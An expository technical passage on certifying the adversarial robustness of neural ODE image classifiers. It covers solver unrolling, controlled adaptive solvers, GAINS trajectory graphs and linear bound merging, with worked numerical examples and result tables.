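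Manzanas Lopez and colleagues saw computation times rise steeply even with very small systems. For a model of a damped oscillator, their fastest method took 34 seconds with two state variables, 146 seconds with three and 441 seconds with four. None of their other three methods finished the four-variable case within the two-hour limit. In a cruise-control problem, replacing a linear model of the cars with a nonlinear one raised the time from 0.86 to 998.7 seconds. Their scaling test on random nonlinear networks used at most five state variables per ODE block. NNVODE also assumes that the dynamics network uses smooth activation functions such as tanh, so it excludes the ReLUs of the running example.

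GoTube, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used for comparison, estimates the reachable set from random samples. Its guarantee is only probabilistic, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with dimension.

Shen and Chou have since raised the 2022 limits. They restrict the polynomials to linear or nearly linear ones, so storage grows with $n^2$ instead of the $n^3$ of full quadratic polynomials, and they use CROWN to bound the neural networks. They report robotics experiments with up to 72 dimensions, but the state in the running example is still seven times larger.

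### Following only the boundary

The exact flow is continuous and has a continuous inverse, since solving the equation backwards in time recovers the starting state. It therefore maps the boundary of a set to the boundary of its image, and the interior to the interior. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, use this to reduce the computation by propagating only the boundary of the starting set. If the boundary's image lies inside a safe region that has no holes, so does the image of the interior.

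They illustrate the saving with a small invertible network that has two inputs and two outputs. Interval bounds on the whole input square were too loose to prove the property, so they had to divide the square. Covering the whole square takes 10,000 small squares, 100 along each side, while covering only its boundary takes 400 short segments.

The running example easily meets the condition on the safe region, because everything after the ODE block is affine and the states that lead to the correct class therefore form a convex region. The difficulty is the high dimension of the state. Dividing each side of an $n$-dimensional box into $k$ parts gives $k^n$ pieces, and the boundary alone has $2n k^{n-1}$, so the boundary method saves a factor of $k/(2n)$. With $n = 2$ and $k = 100$, that factor is 25. With $n = 512$, the method saves nothing until $k$ exceeds 1,024, and by then both counts are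 far too large to enumerate. Even without any division, a 512-dimensional box has 1,024 faces, each a 511-dimensional box.

A solver may also fail to preserve the exact flow's invertibility. The Euler step worked out earlier, $z' = z - \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(2z-1)$, sends every $z$ between 0.5 and 1 to the same value.

### A proof about the wrong function

The same difference between flow and solver affects every certificate of this first kind. Suppose $dz/dt = -z$, $z(0)$ lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$, and $T = 1$. The exact solution multiplies the state by $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, so the reachable set is about $[0.331, 0.405]$. A solver that takes two Euler steps of $0.5$ halves the state at each step, so its output lies in $[0.225, 0.275]$. If the classifier outputs class A when $z(1) > 0.3$ and class B otherwise, the exact flow provably gives class A for every starting state, but the program that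 runs the solver outputs B for all of them.

Smaller steps would bring the two sets closer together, but the proof still wouldn't cover the program. That would require a proven bound on the solver's total error that holds for every altered image and can be subtracted from the margin. An adaptive solver's tolerance is not such a bound, because it limits only the solver's estimate of its error at each step.

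### Unrolling a fixed solver

The second route is to verify the solver's arithmetic by unrolling its fixed steps into a residual network. In the running example, ten Euler steps would unroll into 20 convolutions between the first two convolutions and the pooling layer. The neural ODEs that Yan and colleagues attacked in 2019 used ten Euler steps, so a verifier for residual networks could have handled them without any theory of differential equations.

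How useful the result is depends on the kind of bounds. Take the same equation, $dz/dt = -z$, and one Euler step with $h = 0.5$. The new state is $z - 0.5z = 0.5z$, so its true range is $[0.45, 0.55]$. Interval propagation first bounds the slope term, $-0.5z$, by $[-0.55, -0.45]$, and then adds this to the range of $z$:

$$[0.9 - 0.55,\; 1.1 - 0.45] = [0.35, 0.65].$$

The interval's lower end uses $z = 0.9$ in one term and $z = 1.1$ in the other, as if $z$ and $-z$ were unrelated. The true width shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, but the interval's width grows to 0.3.

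A step of size $h$ multiplies the true width by $1 - h$ and the interval's width by $1 + h$. $N$ steps of size $1/N$ multiply them by $(1-1/N)^N$ and $(1+1/N)^N$, respectively.

| Euler steps from time 0 to 1 | True final width | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.519 |
| 100 | 0.073 | 0.541 |
| Limit of infinitely many | 0.074 | 0.544 |

So the interval ends up $e \approx 2.72$ times as wide as it started, although the true range shrinks by the same factor. A more accurate solver makes the interval slightly wider. Grönwall's inequality also gives a factor of $e$ for this equation, where $L = T = 1$. Interval propagation takes absolute values of the weights, so it cannot distinguish dynamics that shrink perturbations from dynamics that amplify them. Interval bounds would therefore not reflect the stability that Kang and colleagues tried to build into their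 ODE blocks.

Linear bounds are exact here. The verifier substitutes the slope term back to get $z - 0.5z$, combines the coefficients to get $0.5z$, and only then inserts the range of $z$. It does the same at every later step. ReLUs in the dynamics network make the bounds inexact, because each neuron whose input could have either sign adds a gap between its upper and lower lines. The step multiplies that gap by $h$, so a hundred steps of 0.01 add roughly one gap's worth of error in total, before the dynamics amplify or shrink it. Finer steps therefore need not make the linear bounds much worse.

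### What present verifiers do with an unrolled model

The verifier α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, accepts any function that can be written as a computation graph, a finite network of elementary operations without loops. Its 2026 tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* by Li, Zhong and colleagues, starts with the function $x + 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{NN}(x)$, which is effectively an Euler step. Here NN has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs, and $x$ is a number between $-1$ and $1$. The user writes the function in a few lines of PyTorch, and the verifier returns guaranteed bounds on the next state. The tutorial's applications all come from control, but the supported operations include convolutions and everything else an unrolled image classifier needs.

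There are two ways to bound several solver steps. One is to bound a single step, enclose the result in a box and start the next step from that box, as Li and colleagues do in their section on reachability. The other is to put all the steps into one graph and substitute back to the input. The first takes less computation, but each new box discards the relations between the state's components. The loss can be large, as it is for the rotation $dz_1/dt = -z_2$, $dz_2/dt = z_1$ with a square as the starting set. With a new box after every Euler step, the width grows by a factor of $1 + h$ per step, and so by nearly $e$ over one unit of time when the steps are small. With a single graph, the final box only has to contain the original square turned by one radian, so it is about 1.38 times as wide as the square. Over a full turn, the width grows by a factor of about 535 with new boxes and stays about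 the same with a single graph.

Using a single graph increases computation. To draw the two lines for a ReLU, the verifier needs the range of that ReLU's input, and it gets the tightest range by running a separate backward substitution from that layer to the image. A network with $K$ ReLU layers then requires about $K^2/2$ layer substitutions. The running example has 22 ReLU layers with ten Euler steps and 42 with twenty, so doubling the steps raises the number of layer substitutions from 253 to 903.

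If the bounds are inconclusive, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Li and colleagues mostly split the input region, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. This suits a robot with a few state variables, but halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image once would produce $2^{784}$ pieces. The verifier can instead split on the ReLUs, treating a neuron's input as positive in one case and negative in the other. But every solver step adds another copy of the dynamics network, which means more ReLUs to split.

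### How hard the unrolled problem can be

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that the number of steps alone can make exact verification intractable, even for very small states. They apply a ReLU network $N$ with at most four neurons per layer repeatedly to its own output, and ask whether any starting point in a given box ever enters a given target region.

Their proof makes such a network imitate an arbitrary computer program. It stores the program's memory, a string of zeros and ones, as a single number whose base-4 digits are all 1 or 3. Numbers that begin with 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those that begin with 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. The gap between the two groups allows a continuous function such as a ReLU network to read the first digit, and multiplying by 4 moves the next digit into first place. Most points in a box do not represent any memory,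 which made earlier constructions fail. Bournez and colleagues use one of the four numbers as a flag that turns positive when the network reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero. Every point in the target region has a flag of zero, so invalid starting points cannot reach it.

They then transfer the result to discretised neural ODEs with five state variables. The difficulty depends on how the problem specifies the maximum number of steps:

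| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty of an exact verdict |
|---|---|
| Written out step by step, as in an unrolled network | NP-complete |
| Given as an ordinary binary number | NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists |
| None | Undecidable |

Exact verification of ReLU networks was already known to be NP-complete, and the new result in the first row is that a small state does not make it easier. The transfer assumes piecewise affine dynamics that change with time and a particular solver, Lie–Trotter splitting with step size 1, which alternates between two parts of the equation. An Euler step of size 1 with $g(z) = N(z) - z$ gives $z + N(z) - z = N(z)$, so the four-variable result also applies directly to Euler's method. Bournez and colleagues leave open whether the hardness carries over to the exact flow of piecewise affine dynamics.

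These are worst-case results about artificial networks that repeatedly multiply small differences by 4. Bournez and colleagues believe that dynamics which never expand distances avoid the two harder classes, though they have not proved it. They suggest in an appendix that their theorem explains why verifiers slow down at long integration times, but they concede in the main text that a worst-case analysis doesn't explain how verifiers behave on trained networks. The theorem also concerns exact verdicts, so it does not rule out fast incomplete verifiers.

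### Fixed steps and adaptive solvers

If the deployed classifier uses the same fixed steps as the unrolled network, the certificate covers the function that actually classifies the images. However, the steps must be small enough for the image that needs the smallest steps. For $dz/dt = -15z$, Euler steps of 0.1 shrink the state, but steps of 0.2 multiply it by $-2$, so the computed state grows while the exact one decays. Choosing small steps for safety adds computation on every image, including those that could use larger steps.

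If the deployed solver is adaptive, unrolling the steps it takes on the unaltered image proves nothing about altered images that trigger different steps. The obstacle is the solver's loop. A computation graph has a fixed length, so a verifier would need a separate graph for every possible pattern of accepted and rejected steps. Within each graph, α,β-CROWN could still bound expressions that involve the uncertain step size, because it has linear bounds for products of two uncertain quantities. For instance, if $x \ge a$ and $y \ge b$, then $(x-a)(y-b) \ge 0$, so $xy \ge bx + ay - ab$. However, uncertainty about the step sizes and arrival times would loosen all the later bounds.

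## Adaptive solvers restricted to a grid of step sizes

An adaptive solver is hard to verify because its step sizes vary continuously with the image. In a 2022 workshop paper, *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues presented an early version of GAINS and proposed a controlled adaptive solver (CAS). CAS still estimates its error at every step and adjusts the step size in response, but it can only choose from a short list of sizes.

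### The three-way rule

A CAS computes $\delta$, the estimated error divided by the tolerance, in the same way as an ordinary adaptive solver. It then replaces the ordinary update, which multiplies $h$ by $\delta^{-1/p}$, with

$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} \alpha h & \text{if } \delta \le \alpha^{-p}, \\ h & \text{if } \alpha^{-p} < \delta \le 1, \\ h/\alpha & \text{if } \delta > 1, \end{cases}$$

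where $\alpha$ is a whole number greater than 1. As in an ordinary solver, a $\delta$ above 1 means that the solver rejects the step and tries again. Zeqiri and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$ in all their experiments, and dopri5 has $p = 5$, so the lower threshold is $2^{-5} = 1/32 \approx 0.031$.

| $\delta$ | Ordinary rule multiplies $h$ by | CAS multiplies $h$ by | Outcome for the CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
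| 0.02 | 2.19 | 2 | accepts, doubles the next step |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1 | accepts, keeps the step size |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1/2 | rejects, tries half the step |

The ordinary rule assumes that the error grows like $h^p$, so doubling the step multiplies $\delta$ by 32. The solver therefore doubles the step only if the resulting $\delta$ should still be at most 1. If $\delta = 0.02$, the expected value after doubling is 0.64. If $\delta = 3$, the expected value after halving is $3/32 \approx 0.09$, well below 1. The assumption holds for smooth dynamics, but the ReLUs in the running example have kinks where the error can behave differently. If a doubled step is too long, the solver rejects it, wasting one attempt.

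From a first step size $h_0$, a CAS can reach three (time, step size) pairs after one attempted step: $(0, h_0/2)$, $(h_0, h_0)$ and $(h_0, 2h_0)$. After two attempts there are nine possible pairs, rather than a continuous region of them. Since $\alpha$ is a whole number, a longer step covers a whole number of shorter ones, so different paths often stop at the same times. If $h_0 = 0.4$ and no step may be shorter than 0.02, the possible sizes up to the end time of 1 are 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and every stop is at a multiple of 0.025.

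### The last step, the shortest step and the first step

A solver at time 0.9 with $h = 0.3$ would overshoot the end time of 1, so the CAS clips the step to the remaining 0.1. Clipping can introduce step sizes that are not on the original list. With $h_0 = 0.3$, halving and doubling never produce 0.1, nor the 0.05 that the solver tries next if it rejects the clipped step.

Two limits keep the number of possibilities finite. The step size has a minimum of 0.02, and the solver may reject at most two steps after clipping. When a rejection runs into either limit, the solver stops enforcing the tolerance, fixes the step size, and accepts every remaining step. The output may then be a poor approximation to the differential equation, but a verifier can still bound it because the solver still follows a known rule. Zeqiri and colleagues report that these limits took effect only early in training.

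The first step needs separate treatment because there is no previous step to adjust. During training, the solver starts with the proposal

$$\tilde h_0 = \frac{\|z(0)\|_1}{100\,\|g(z(0),0)\|_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Over a step of this length the state would change by about 1% of its size. (If either norm is almost zero, the proposal is $10^{-5}$.) The solver tries this step, computes $\delta$, and applies the ordinary continuous rule once to get $h_0$.

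At test time this procedure would undo the benefit of the grid. Every altered image would have its own $h_0$, and since all later step sizes are multiples or fractions of $h_0$, the whole grid would vary continuously with the image. The formula also divides one uncertain quantity by another, and linear bounds on such a quotient are loose. So the solver keeps a running average $\eta$ of $h_0$ during training, updated as $\eta \leftarrow 0.9\,\eta + 0.1\,h_0$, and starts every test image with $h_0 = \eta$. An old value's weight in this average halves after about seven updates, so $\eta$ mostly reflects the end of training. If this initial step is too long for an image, the solver rejects it and halves it until it is short enough.

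### How many extra steps the grid costs

Zeqiri and colleagues argue that a CAS needs at most $\alpha$ times as many steps as the adaptive solver it replaces, because the grid always contains a step size at most $\alpha$ times smaller than the one the ordinary solver picks, and the CAS uses that one. With $\alpha = 2$, the number of steps at most doubles. For example, when $\delta = 0.04$, the ordinary rule would multiply $h$ by 1.90, while the CAS leaves $h$ unchanged because 0.04 is just above the threshold.

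The argument assumes that the ordinary solver never changes its step size by more than a factor of $\alpha$ at once, but its usual settings allow much larger changes. In *torchdiffeq*, the solver package by Chen (2021) that GAINS extends, a step can by default grow up to tenfold or shrink to a fifth. Suppose the first step covers a thousandth of the interval and the error stays negligible. A solver that grows its step tenfold each time finishes in four steps, while one that only doubles it needs ten. Shrinking to a fifth or less takes three halvings, and each requires a rejected attempt. These attempts add computation, since according to Chen, dopri5 evaluates the dynamics network about six times per step, which means twelve convolutions in the running example. A sensible stored first step makes such extreme cases less likely, but the factor of $\alpha$ is only a rule of thumb.

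### Comparisons with ordinary dopri5

Zeqiri and colleagues first compared the two solvers on the one-dimensional equation

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z \cos\!\big(0.8 \cos^2 t + t\big).$$

Zeqiri and colleagues drew 2,000 starting values between $-2.5$ and 2.5, solved the equation up to time 5 with eleven tolerances from $10^{-6}$ to 2.42, and measured the error against a more accurate solver, dopri8. For a given average number of steps, the CAS and ordinary dopri5 had similar errors. The test is easy, though, because the equation is linear in $z$, although they call it nonlinear. The solution that starts at 2 is therefore exactly twice the solution that starts at 1, and the 2,000 solutions differ only in scale.

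A second comparison used neural ODEs trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST with ordinary dopri5, so any advantage from training went to the ordinary solver. On the first 1,000 test images, with the same tolerance of 0.005, the CAS tended to take more steps. Among images that took the same number of steps, its errors were significantly smaller. This comparison may favor the CAS, because a solver that takes more steps overall will finish in, say, five steps only on the easier images. Halving the ordinary solver's tolerance, which should shorten its steps by about 13%, makes the comparison fairer. The ordinary solver then tended to take more steps than the CAS and still had larger errors. The extra steps the CAS takes at equal tolerance therefore seem to improve its accuracy.

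To test whether the restriction changes classification accuracy, Zeqiri and colleagues trained networks with each solver, three times per setting, and attacked them with 200 iterations of PGD. The adversarially trained networks used a training radius of 0.11.

| Data and training | Solver | Unaltered | Attacked, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Attacked, $\varepsilon = 0.15$ | Attacked, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
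|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | dopri5 | 99.2 ± 0.1% | 24.5 ± 2.0% | 1.9 ± 0.7% | 0.0 ± 0.2% |
| | CAS | 98.8 ± 0.4% | 23.2 ± 3.5% | 2.5 ± 1.6% | 0.3 ± 0.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial | dopri5 | 99.2 ± 0.2% | 95.9 ± 0.2% | 88.5 ± 0.6% | 54.6 ± 2.4% |
| | CAS | 99.2 ± 0.1% | 95.4 ± 0.4% | 88.3 ± 0.6% | 59.4 ± 3.2% |
| FashionMNIST, standard | dopri5 | 90.3 ± 0.4% | 1.3 ± 1.6% | 0.5 ± 0.7% | – |
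| | CAS | 88.6 ± 1.2% | 0.1 ± 0.1% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | – |
| FashionMNIST, adversarial | dopri5 | 80.8 ± 0.5% | 70.3 ± 0.3% | 53.6 ± 3.1% | – |
| | CAS | 80.9 ± 0.7% | 70.2 ± 0.5% | 47.1 ± 3.7% | – |

Ordinary dopri5 has the higher mean accuracy in nine of the fourteen comparisons and the CAS in four, with one tie. Zeqiri and colleagues consider the differences statistically insignificant because the one-standard-deviation ranges always overlap. In the printed figures, the ranges narrowly fail to overlap for unaltered FashionMNIST images after standard training, where one starts at 89.9% and the other ends at 89.8%, although rounding could account for that. Overlapping ranges are also a weak test with only three runs per setting. The data rule out a large loss of accuracy on MNIST, but not a loss of a few points on FashionMNIST.

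### An attack on the step sizes

If small changes to an image rarely changed the solver's steps, following only the unaltered image's trajectory would be nearly enough for verification. Zeqiri and colleagues tested this premise with an attack that counts as successful if it changes the solver trajectory in any way, regardless of the predicted class.

The attack uses PGD on the error estimates of the first two steps, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. It pushes each towards the nearer threshold, $1/32$ or 1, to change the solver's decision. Seven variants combine the two targets differently. One attacks only $\delta_1$, another attacks the sum, and the rest divide the 100 iterations between the two steps in various proportions. The attack tries them in turn until one succeeds. These are the success rates on the first 1,000 MNIST test images.

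| Training | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.15$ | $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial, training radius 0.11 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GAINS, training radius 0.11 | 73.4% | 86.3% | 95.5% |
| GAINS, training radius 0.22 | 65.2% | 75.3% | 82.2% |

Certified training makes the trajectory more stable, but at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ most images still have more than one possible trajectory. The true rates may be higher, since the attack measures the distance to each threshold by subtraction and can therefore target the one that is harder to reach. When the error $\delta$ is 0.5, for example, the attack pushes the error down sixteenfold toward $1/32$, although doubling it would reach the other threshold, 1.

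An attack can change the solver's trajectory without changing the predicted class. GAINS proved 89.0% of these images both correct and robust at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for the networks trained with radius 0.11. Since the attack changed the steps for 73.4%, there must be at least 62.4% of the images for which an attack can change the steps but provably not the class. This is plausible because the solver accepts a step only if its estimated error, summed over all 512 numbers in the state, is at most 0.005, so two acceptable trajectories should usually end close together. Still, certificates that covered only the unaltered image's trajectory would be invalid for roughly two thirds of the images or more.

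### Which program the certificate covers

A GAINS certificate applies only to the classifier that runs the CAS with the stored first step and the same $\alpha$, tolerance and limits that the verifier assumed. If someone replaces the CAS with ordinary dopri5 to save steps, the certificate no longer covers the deployed classifier, even though the two solvers usually agree closely. Changing the stored step from 0.40 to 0.41 has the same effect, because the solver then stops at different times. The comparisons with dopri5 above don't extend a certificate from one solver to the other, because they only measure averages over test images.

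Batches raise a similar problem. Programs normally classify many images at once, and *Neural Spatio-Temporal Point Processes* (2020) describes the standard method, which stacks the states of all the images into one large differential equation. According to *Accelerating massive ensembles of ordinary differential equations* (2026), all the trajectories in torchdiffeq then advance with a single step size. By default, torchdiffeq uses the root mean square of the errors in the whole stacked state to decide whether to accept a step. If one image in a batch of 100 has a $\delta$ of 3 and the others have 0.1, the combined value is $\sqrt{(9 + 99 \cdot 0.01)/100} \approx 0.32$, so the solver accepts a step that it would reject if it processed the image with a $\delta$ of 3 alone.

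Zeqiri and colleagues do not specify whether $\delta$ in their CAS refers to one image or the whole batch, and the instructions that ETH Zurich's SRI Lab published with the code do not clarify this. One hint that the batch shares a single $\delta$ is that, in the formula for the first step during training, the cutoff for an almost-zero norm grows with the batch size. That would make sense if the norm were a sum over the batch.

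The verifier computes which steps the solver might take on altered versions of a single image. If the deployed program shares its steps across a batch, the other images can cause steps that the verifier did not cover, and the certificate may not hold. An attacker who controls one of those other images could then influence the classification of a certified image without touching it. If the attack used to measure accuracy also ran on shared batches, it would test a slightly different function from the certified one, and accuracy under attack would no longer be a guaranteed upper bound on certified accuracy.

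Classifying images one at a time avoids the problem, as does using a solver that keeps a separate step size for each image, such as *torchode* (2022). According to the torchode documentation, this makes a model's predictions independent of the rest of the batch. The solver wastes some computation, however, because it keeps evaluating the dynamics network on every member of the batch until the slowest one finishes. In an example with five problems that needed between 201 and 235 steps, each used 1,412 evaluations, as many as the slowest required. Using torchode for a certified classifier would also require adding the three-way rule and the stored first step to it.

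## Bounding every path the solver can take

For a given set of images, a controlled adaptive solver has only finitely many possible trajectories, but their number grows exponentially with the integration time, so a verifier cannot bound each one separately. GAINS (Graph based Abstract Interpretation for NODEs) collects them all in a trajectory graph. Each vertex is a (time, step size) pair that the solver might reach, together with a lower and an upper bound on every number in the state. Each edge leads from one pair to a pair that could come next. Trajectories that reach the same pair share a vertex, so the verifier bounds the solver step from that vertex only once.

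### One solver step on a set of states

Zeqiri and colleagues call the basic operation an abstract solver step, which is an ordinary solver step with intervals in place of numbers. Since $t$ and $h$ are fixed at each vertex, the usual interval rules apply. The step produces an interval for every number in the new state and an interval for the error $\delta$.

The verifier compares the interval for $\delta$ with the solver's two thresholds, $\alpha^{-p}$ and 1. If the whole interval lies between them, every state in the set keeps its step size. If the interval contains a threshold, different states may lead to different decisions, so the verifier uses trajectory splitting, which follows each possible decision along its own edge.

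For example, let $dz/dt = -z$, with $z(0)$ anywhere in $[0.8, 1.2]$, an end time of $1/2$, a first step of $1/2$ and $\alpha = 2$. The solver computes one proposal with Euler's method and another with Heun's method, which averages the slopes at the start and end of the Euler step. If it accepts the step, it keeps Heun's result. For a step of size $h$, the proposals are $(1-h)z$ and $(1 - h + h^2/2)z$, so they differ by $h^2 z/2$. With a tolerance of $\tau = 1/8$, this gives $\delta = z$ for the first step. The difference scales like $h^2$, so $p = 2$ and the thresholds are $1/4$ and $1$. The solver therefore accepts the first step if $z(0) \le 1$ and rejects it otherwise.

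Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds. It puts the slope at the start in $[-1.2, -0.8]$, the end of the Euler step in $[0.2, 0.8]$, and the slope there in $[-0.8, -0.2]$. The difference between the slopes then lies in $[0, 1]$. The proposals differ by $h/2 = 1/4$ times this difference, and dividing by the tolerance puts $\delta$ in $[0, 2]$, although its true range is $[0.8, 1.2]$. Because $[0, 2]$ contains both thresholds, the verifier allows all three decisions, including a doubling that no starting state can cause. The extra decision is harmless here because any accepted step ends the integration, but with a later end time it would add a vertex that the solver never visits.

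### Building the graph

The verifier starts building the graph from a single vertex, $(0, h_0)$, because the solver uses the same stored first step size for every test image. It performs an abstract solver step there and adds a vertex for each possible outcome. It then repeats this at the earliest vertex in time that has no outgoing edges, breaking ties by choosing the largest step size. It stops when only the final vertex, $(T, 0)$, has no outgoing edges.

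Zeqiri and colleagues illustrate this with $h_0 = 1/2$, $\alpha = 2$ and $T = 1$. At the first vertex the bounds on $\delta$ rule out doubling, so the solver either keeps its step size or rejects the step. At the second vertex, $(0, 1/4)$, they rule out rejection, so the solver either keeps its step size or doubles it. To complete the graph, suppose that the solver may keep or reject any step of $1/2$ and keep or double any step of $1/4$.

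| Order | Vertex (time, step size) | Possible decisions | Next vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1/2) | keep, reject | (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1/4) |
| 2 | (0, 1/4) | keep, double | (1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2) |
| 3 | (1/4, 1/2) | keep, reject | (3/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/4) |
| 4 | (1/4, 1/4) | keep, double | (1/2, 1/4), (1/2, 1/2) |
| 5 | (1/2, 1/2) | keep, reject | (1, 0), (1/2, 1/4) |
| 6 | (1/2, 1/4) | keep, double | (3/4, 1/4) |
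| 7 | (3/4, 1/4) | keep, double | (1, 0) |

In row 3, the solver reaches time $3/4$ with a step of $1/2$. That step would overshoot the end, so the solver clips it to $1/4$. In row 6, it clips the doubled step in the same way, and both decisions lead to the same vertex.

The processing order matters because of rejections. An accepted step leads to a later time, and a rejected one leads to the same time with a smaller step size, so every edge points to a vertex later in the order. When the verifier reaches a vertex, it has therefore already processed everything that leads there. If it had processed $(1/4, 1/4)$ before $(1/4, 1/2)$, the rejection in row 3 could have widened the bounds at $(1/4, 1/4)$ afterwards, forcing the verifier to repeat that step and everything that followed from it.

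### Merging trajectories

Five of the eight vertices in this example have two incoming edges. When a second trajectory arrives at a vertex, the verifier replaces the stored bounds with the smallest intervals that contain both the old and the new ones. If the bounds on a number are $[0.2, 0.3]$ along one trajectory and $[0.8, 0.9]$ along another, the vertex stores $[0.2, 0.9]$, which includes values between 0.3 and 0.8 that neither trajectory can reach.

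Merging is valid because the solver's next decision depends only on its current time, step size and state. The safety limits described earlier are a small exception, because a (time, step size) pair does not record whether the solver has hit a limit and stopped checking its error. A verifier has to store that information separately or allow for both possibilities.

Even in the small example, the verifier needs only seven abstract steps to cover the graph's nine different trajectories, which contain 43 attempted steps in total. Later end times give the following numbers under the same assumptions about splitting.

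| End time $T$ | Trajectories | Abstract steps with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 227 | 15 |
| 4 | 147,494 | 31 |

### How large the graph can get

To limit the number of vertices in general, Zeqiri and colleagues arrange them in rows, one for each step size. Because $\alpha$ is a whole number, all the stops lie on a grid whose spacing is at least the minimum step size $h_{\min}$. Each row therefore has at most $T/h_{\min}$ vertices. Step sizes range from $h_{\min}$ to $T$ and grow by a factor of $\alpha$ from one row to the next, which limits the number of rows. The product is

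$$\frac{T}{h_{\min}} \cdot \frac{\log T - \log h_{\min}}{\log \alpha} .$$

For the image classifier, with $T = 1$, $h_{\min} = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 2$, the formula gives about $50 \times 5.64 \approx 282$ vertices. This is slightly too low in the worst case, because six step sizes can fit into the range (0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64), giving 300 vertices. Clipped steps can also end at times off the grid, which adds a few more.

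If $h_{\min}$ and $\alpha$ are constants, the number of vertices is $O(T \log T)$. Since a graph with $v$ vertices has at most $v(v-1)/2$ edges, Zeqiri and colleagues conclude that GAINS needs to consider at most $O(T^2 \log^2 T)$ solver steps. This bound is correct but very loose, because the solver has only three possible decisions and so no vertex has more than three outgoing edges. With 282 vertices, that limits the graph to 846 edges, compared with 39,621 under the general formula. A single abstract step per vertex finds all of its successors, so the interval version needs at most 282 abstract steps, and this bound grows like $T \log T$.

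In the more precise version of GAINS, which uses linear bounds, the work does grow like $v^2$ if the verifier computes the bounds at every vertex by substituting back to the start. It then makes $v$ passes, each over up to $3v$ edges.

The notation also omits large constants. Halving $h_{\min}$ to 0.01 raises the limit from 282 to 664 vertices, and reducing it to 0.001 raises the limit to almost 10,000. One abstract dopri5 step in the running example involves about twelve convolutions, and with linear bounds, each ReLU layer that follows them may need its own substitution pass. Zeqiri and colleagues give the overall runtime as $O(d + T^2 \log^2 T)$, where $d$ is the dimension of the state. The plus sign must be informal, because every solver step processes all $d$ numbers, so the two terms should multiply.

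Even so, the cost is polynomial. This does not contradict the hardness results of Bournez and colleagues, which concern exact verdicts.

### Linear bounds along the edges

Linear bound propagation can also run over the graph. The verifier first builds the graph and stores the numerical bounds at every vertex, which it needs to choose the linear bounds for each ReLU. It then starts at the final vertex with the expression to be bounded, for example the difference between two logits, and substitutes backwards along every incoming edge. This gives a linear bound on the final expression in terms of the state at each preceding vertex. The verifier repeats this until it reaches $(0, h_0)$, then continues through the first two convolutions to the pixels, as in any layered network.

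When a vertex in a trajectory graph has several successors, the solver takes only one of them. The verifier therefore needs one linear function that lies above all of the successors' upper bounds, and another that lies below all of their lower bounds. Adding the bounds would be meaningless here, though the verifier does add them in a general computation graph. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) describes backward substitution for such graphs, where the verifier stores, for each node, the coefficients of linear bounds on the output. A value that feeds into two later operations affects the output through both, so the verifier adds up the coefficients. In the Euler step $z + h \cdot g(z)$, for instance, $z$ contributes once directly and once through $g$.

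In the example with $dz/dt = -z$, the solver either takes one step of $1/2$, which gives $0.625z$, or rejects that step and takes two steps of $1/4$, which gives $0.78125^2 z \approx 0.610z$. Since $z$ is positive, $0.625z$ is the upper bound and $0.610z$ is the lower bound.

| Method | Bounds on the final state |
|---|---|
| Intervals over the graph | $[0.282, 0.950]$ |
| Linear bounds over the graph | $[0.488, 0.750]$ |
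| True range | $[0.500, 0.732]$ |

The linear bounds are not quite exact, although the dynamics are linear, because GAINS passes the full set of states along each edge, including those that would have led to a different decision. The upper bound of 0.75 comes from a starting state of 1.2 that takes a single step, but the solver rejects that step for every state above 1.

### Merging two bounds with a ReLU

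Usually neither bound is larger everywhere. Zeqiri and colleagues call combining them the linear constraint aggregation problem. Given upper bounds $u^1, \dots, u^m$, each a linear function of a state $z$ in a box $\mathcal{Z}$, they look for the linear function $a \cdot z + c$ that lies above all of them on the box and encloses the smallest volume. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which standard software exists. It is enough to check the corners of the box, because a linear function that lies above the others at every corner also lies above them everywhere inside. But a box in 512 dimensions has $2^{512}$ corners, or about $10^{154}$.

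Their alternative is CURLS (Constraint Unification via ReLU Simplification), which starts from the identity

$$\max(u^1, u^2) = u^1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(u^2 - u^1).$$

The difference $u^2 - u^1$ is itself a linear function of $z$, so its smallest value $l$ and its largest value $u$ over the box are easy to compute. If $l < 0 < u$, the verifier replaces the ReLU with its upper line. Writing $s = u/(u-l)$, the merged bound is

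$$u^1 + s\,(u^2 - u^1 - l) = (1-s)\,u^1 + s\,u^2 + \frac{-l\,u}{u-l},$$

which is a weighted average of the two bounds, raised by a constant. If the difference never changes sign, the ReLU is either zero or the identity, and CURLS simply returns the larger bound. For three or more bounds, it merges two of them, merges the result with the next one, and so on.

Take $z$ in $[-1, 1]$ with the upper bounds $1 + z/2$ and $1 - z/2$. Their difference is $-z$, so $l = -1$, $u = 1$ and $s = 1/2$. The upper line gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z) \le \tfrac12(1 - z)$, and the merged bound is

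$$1 + \tfrac{z}{2} + \tfrac12(1 - z) = 1.5 .$$

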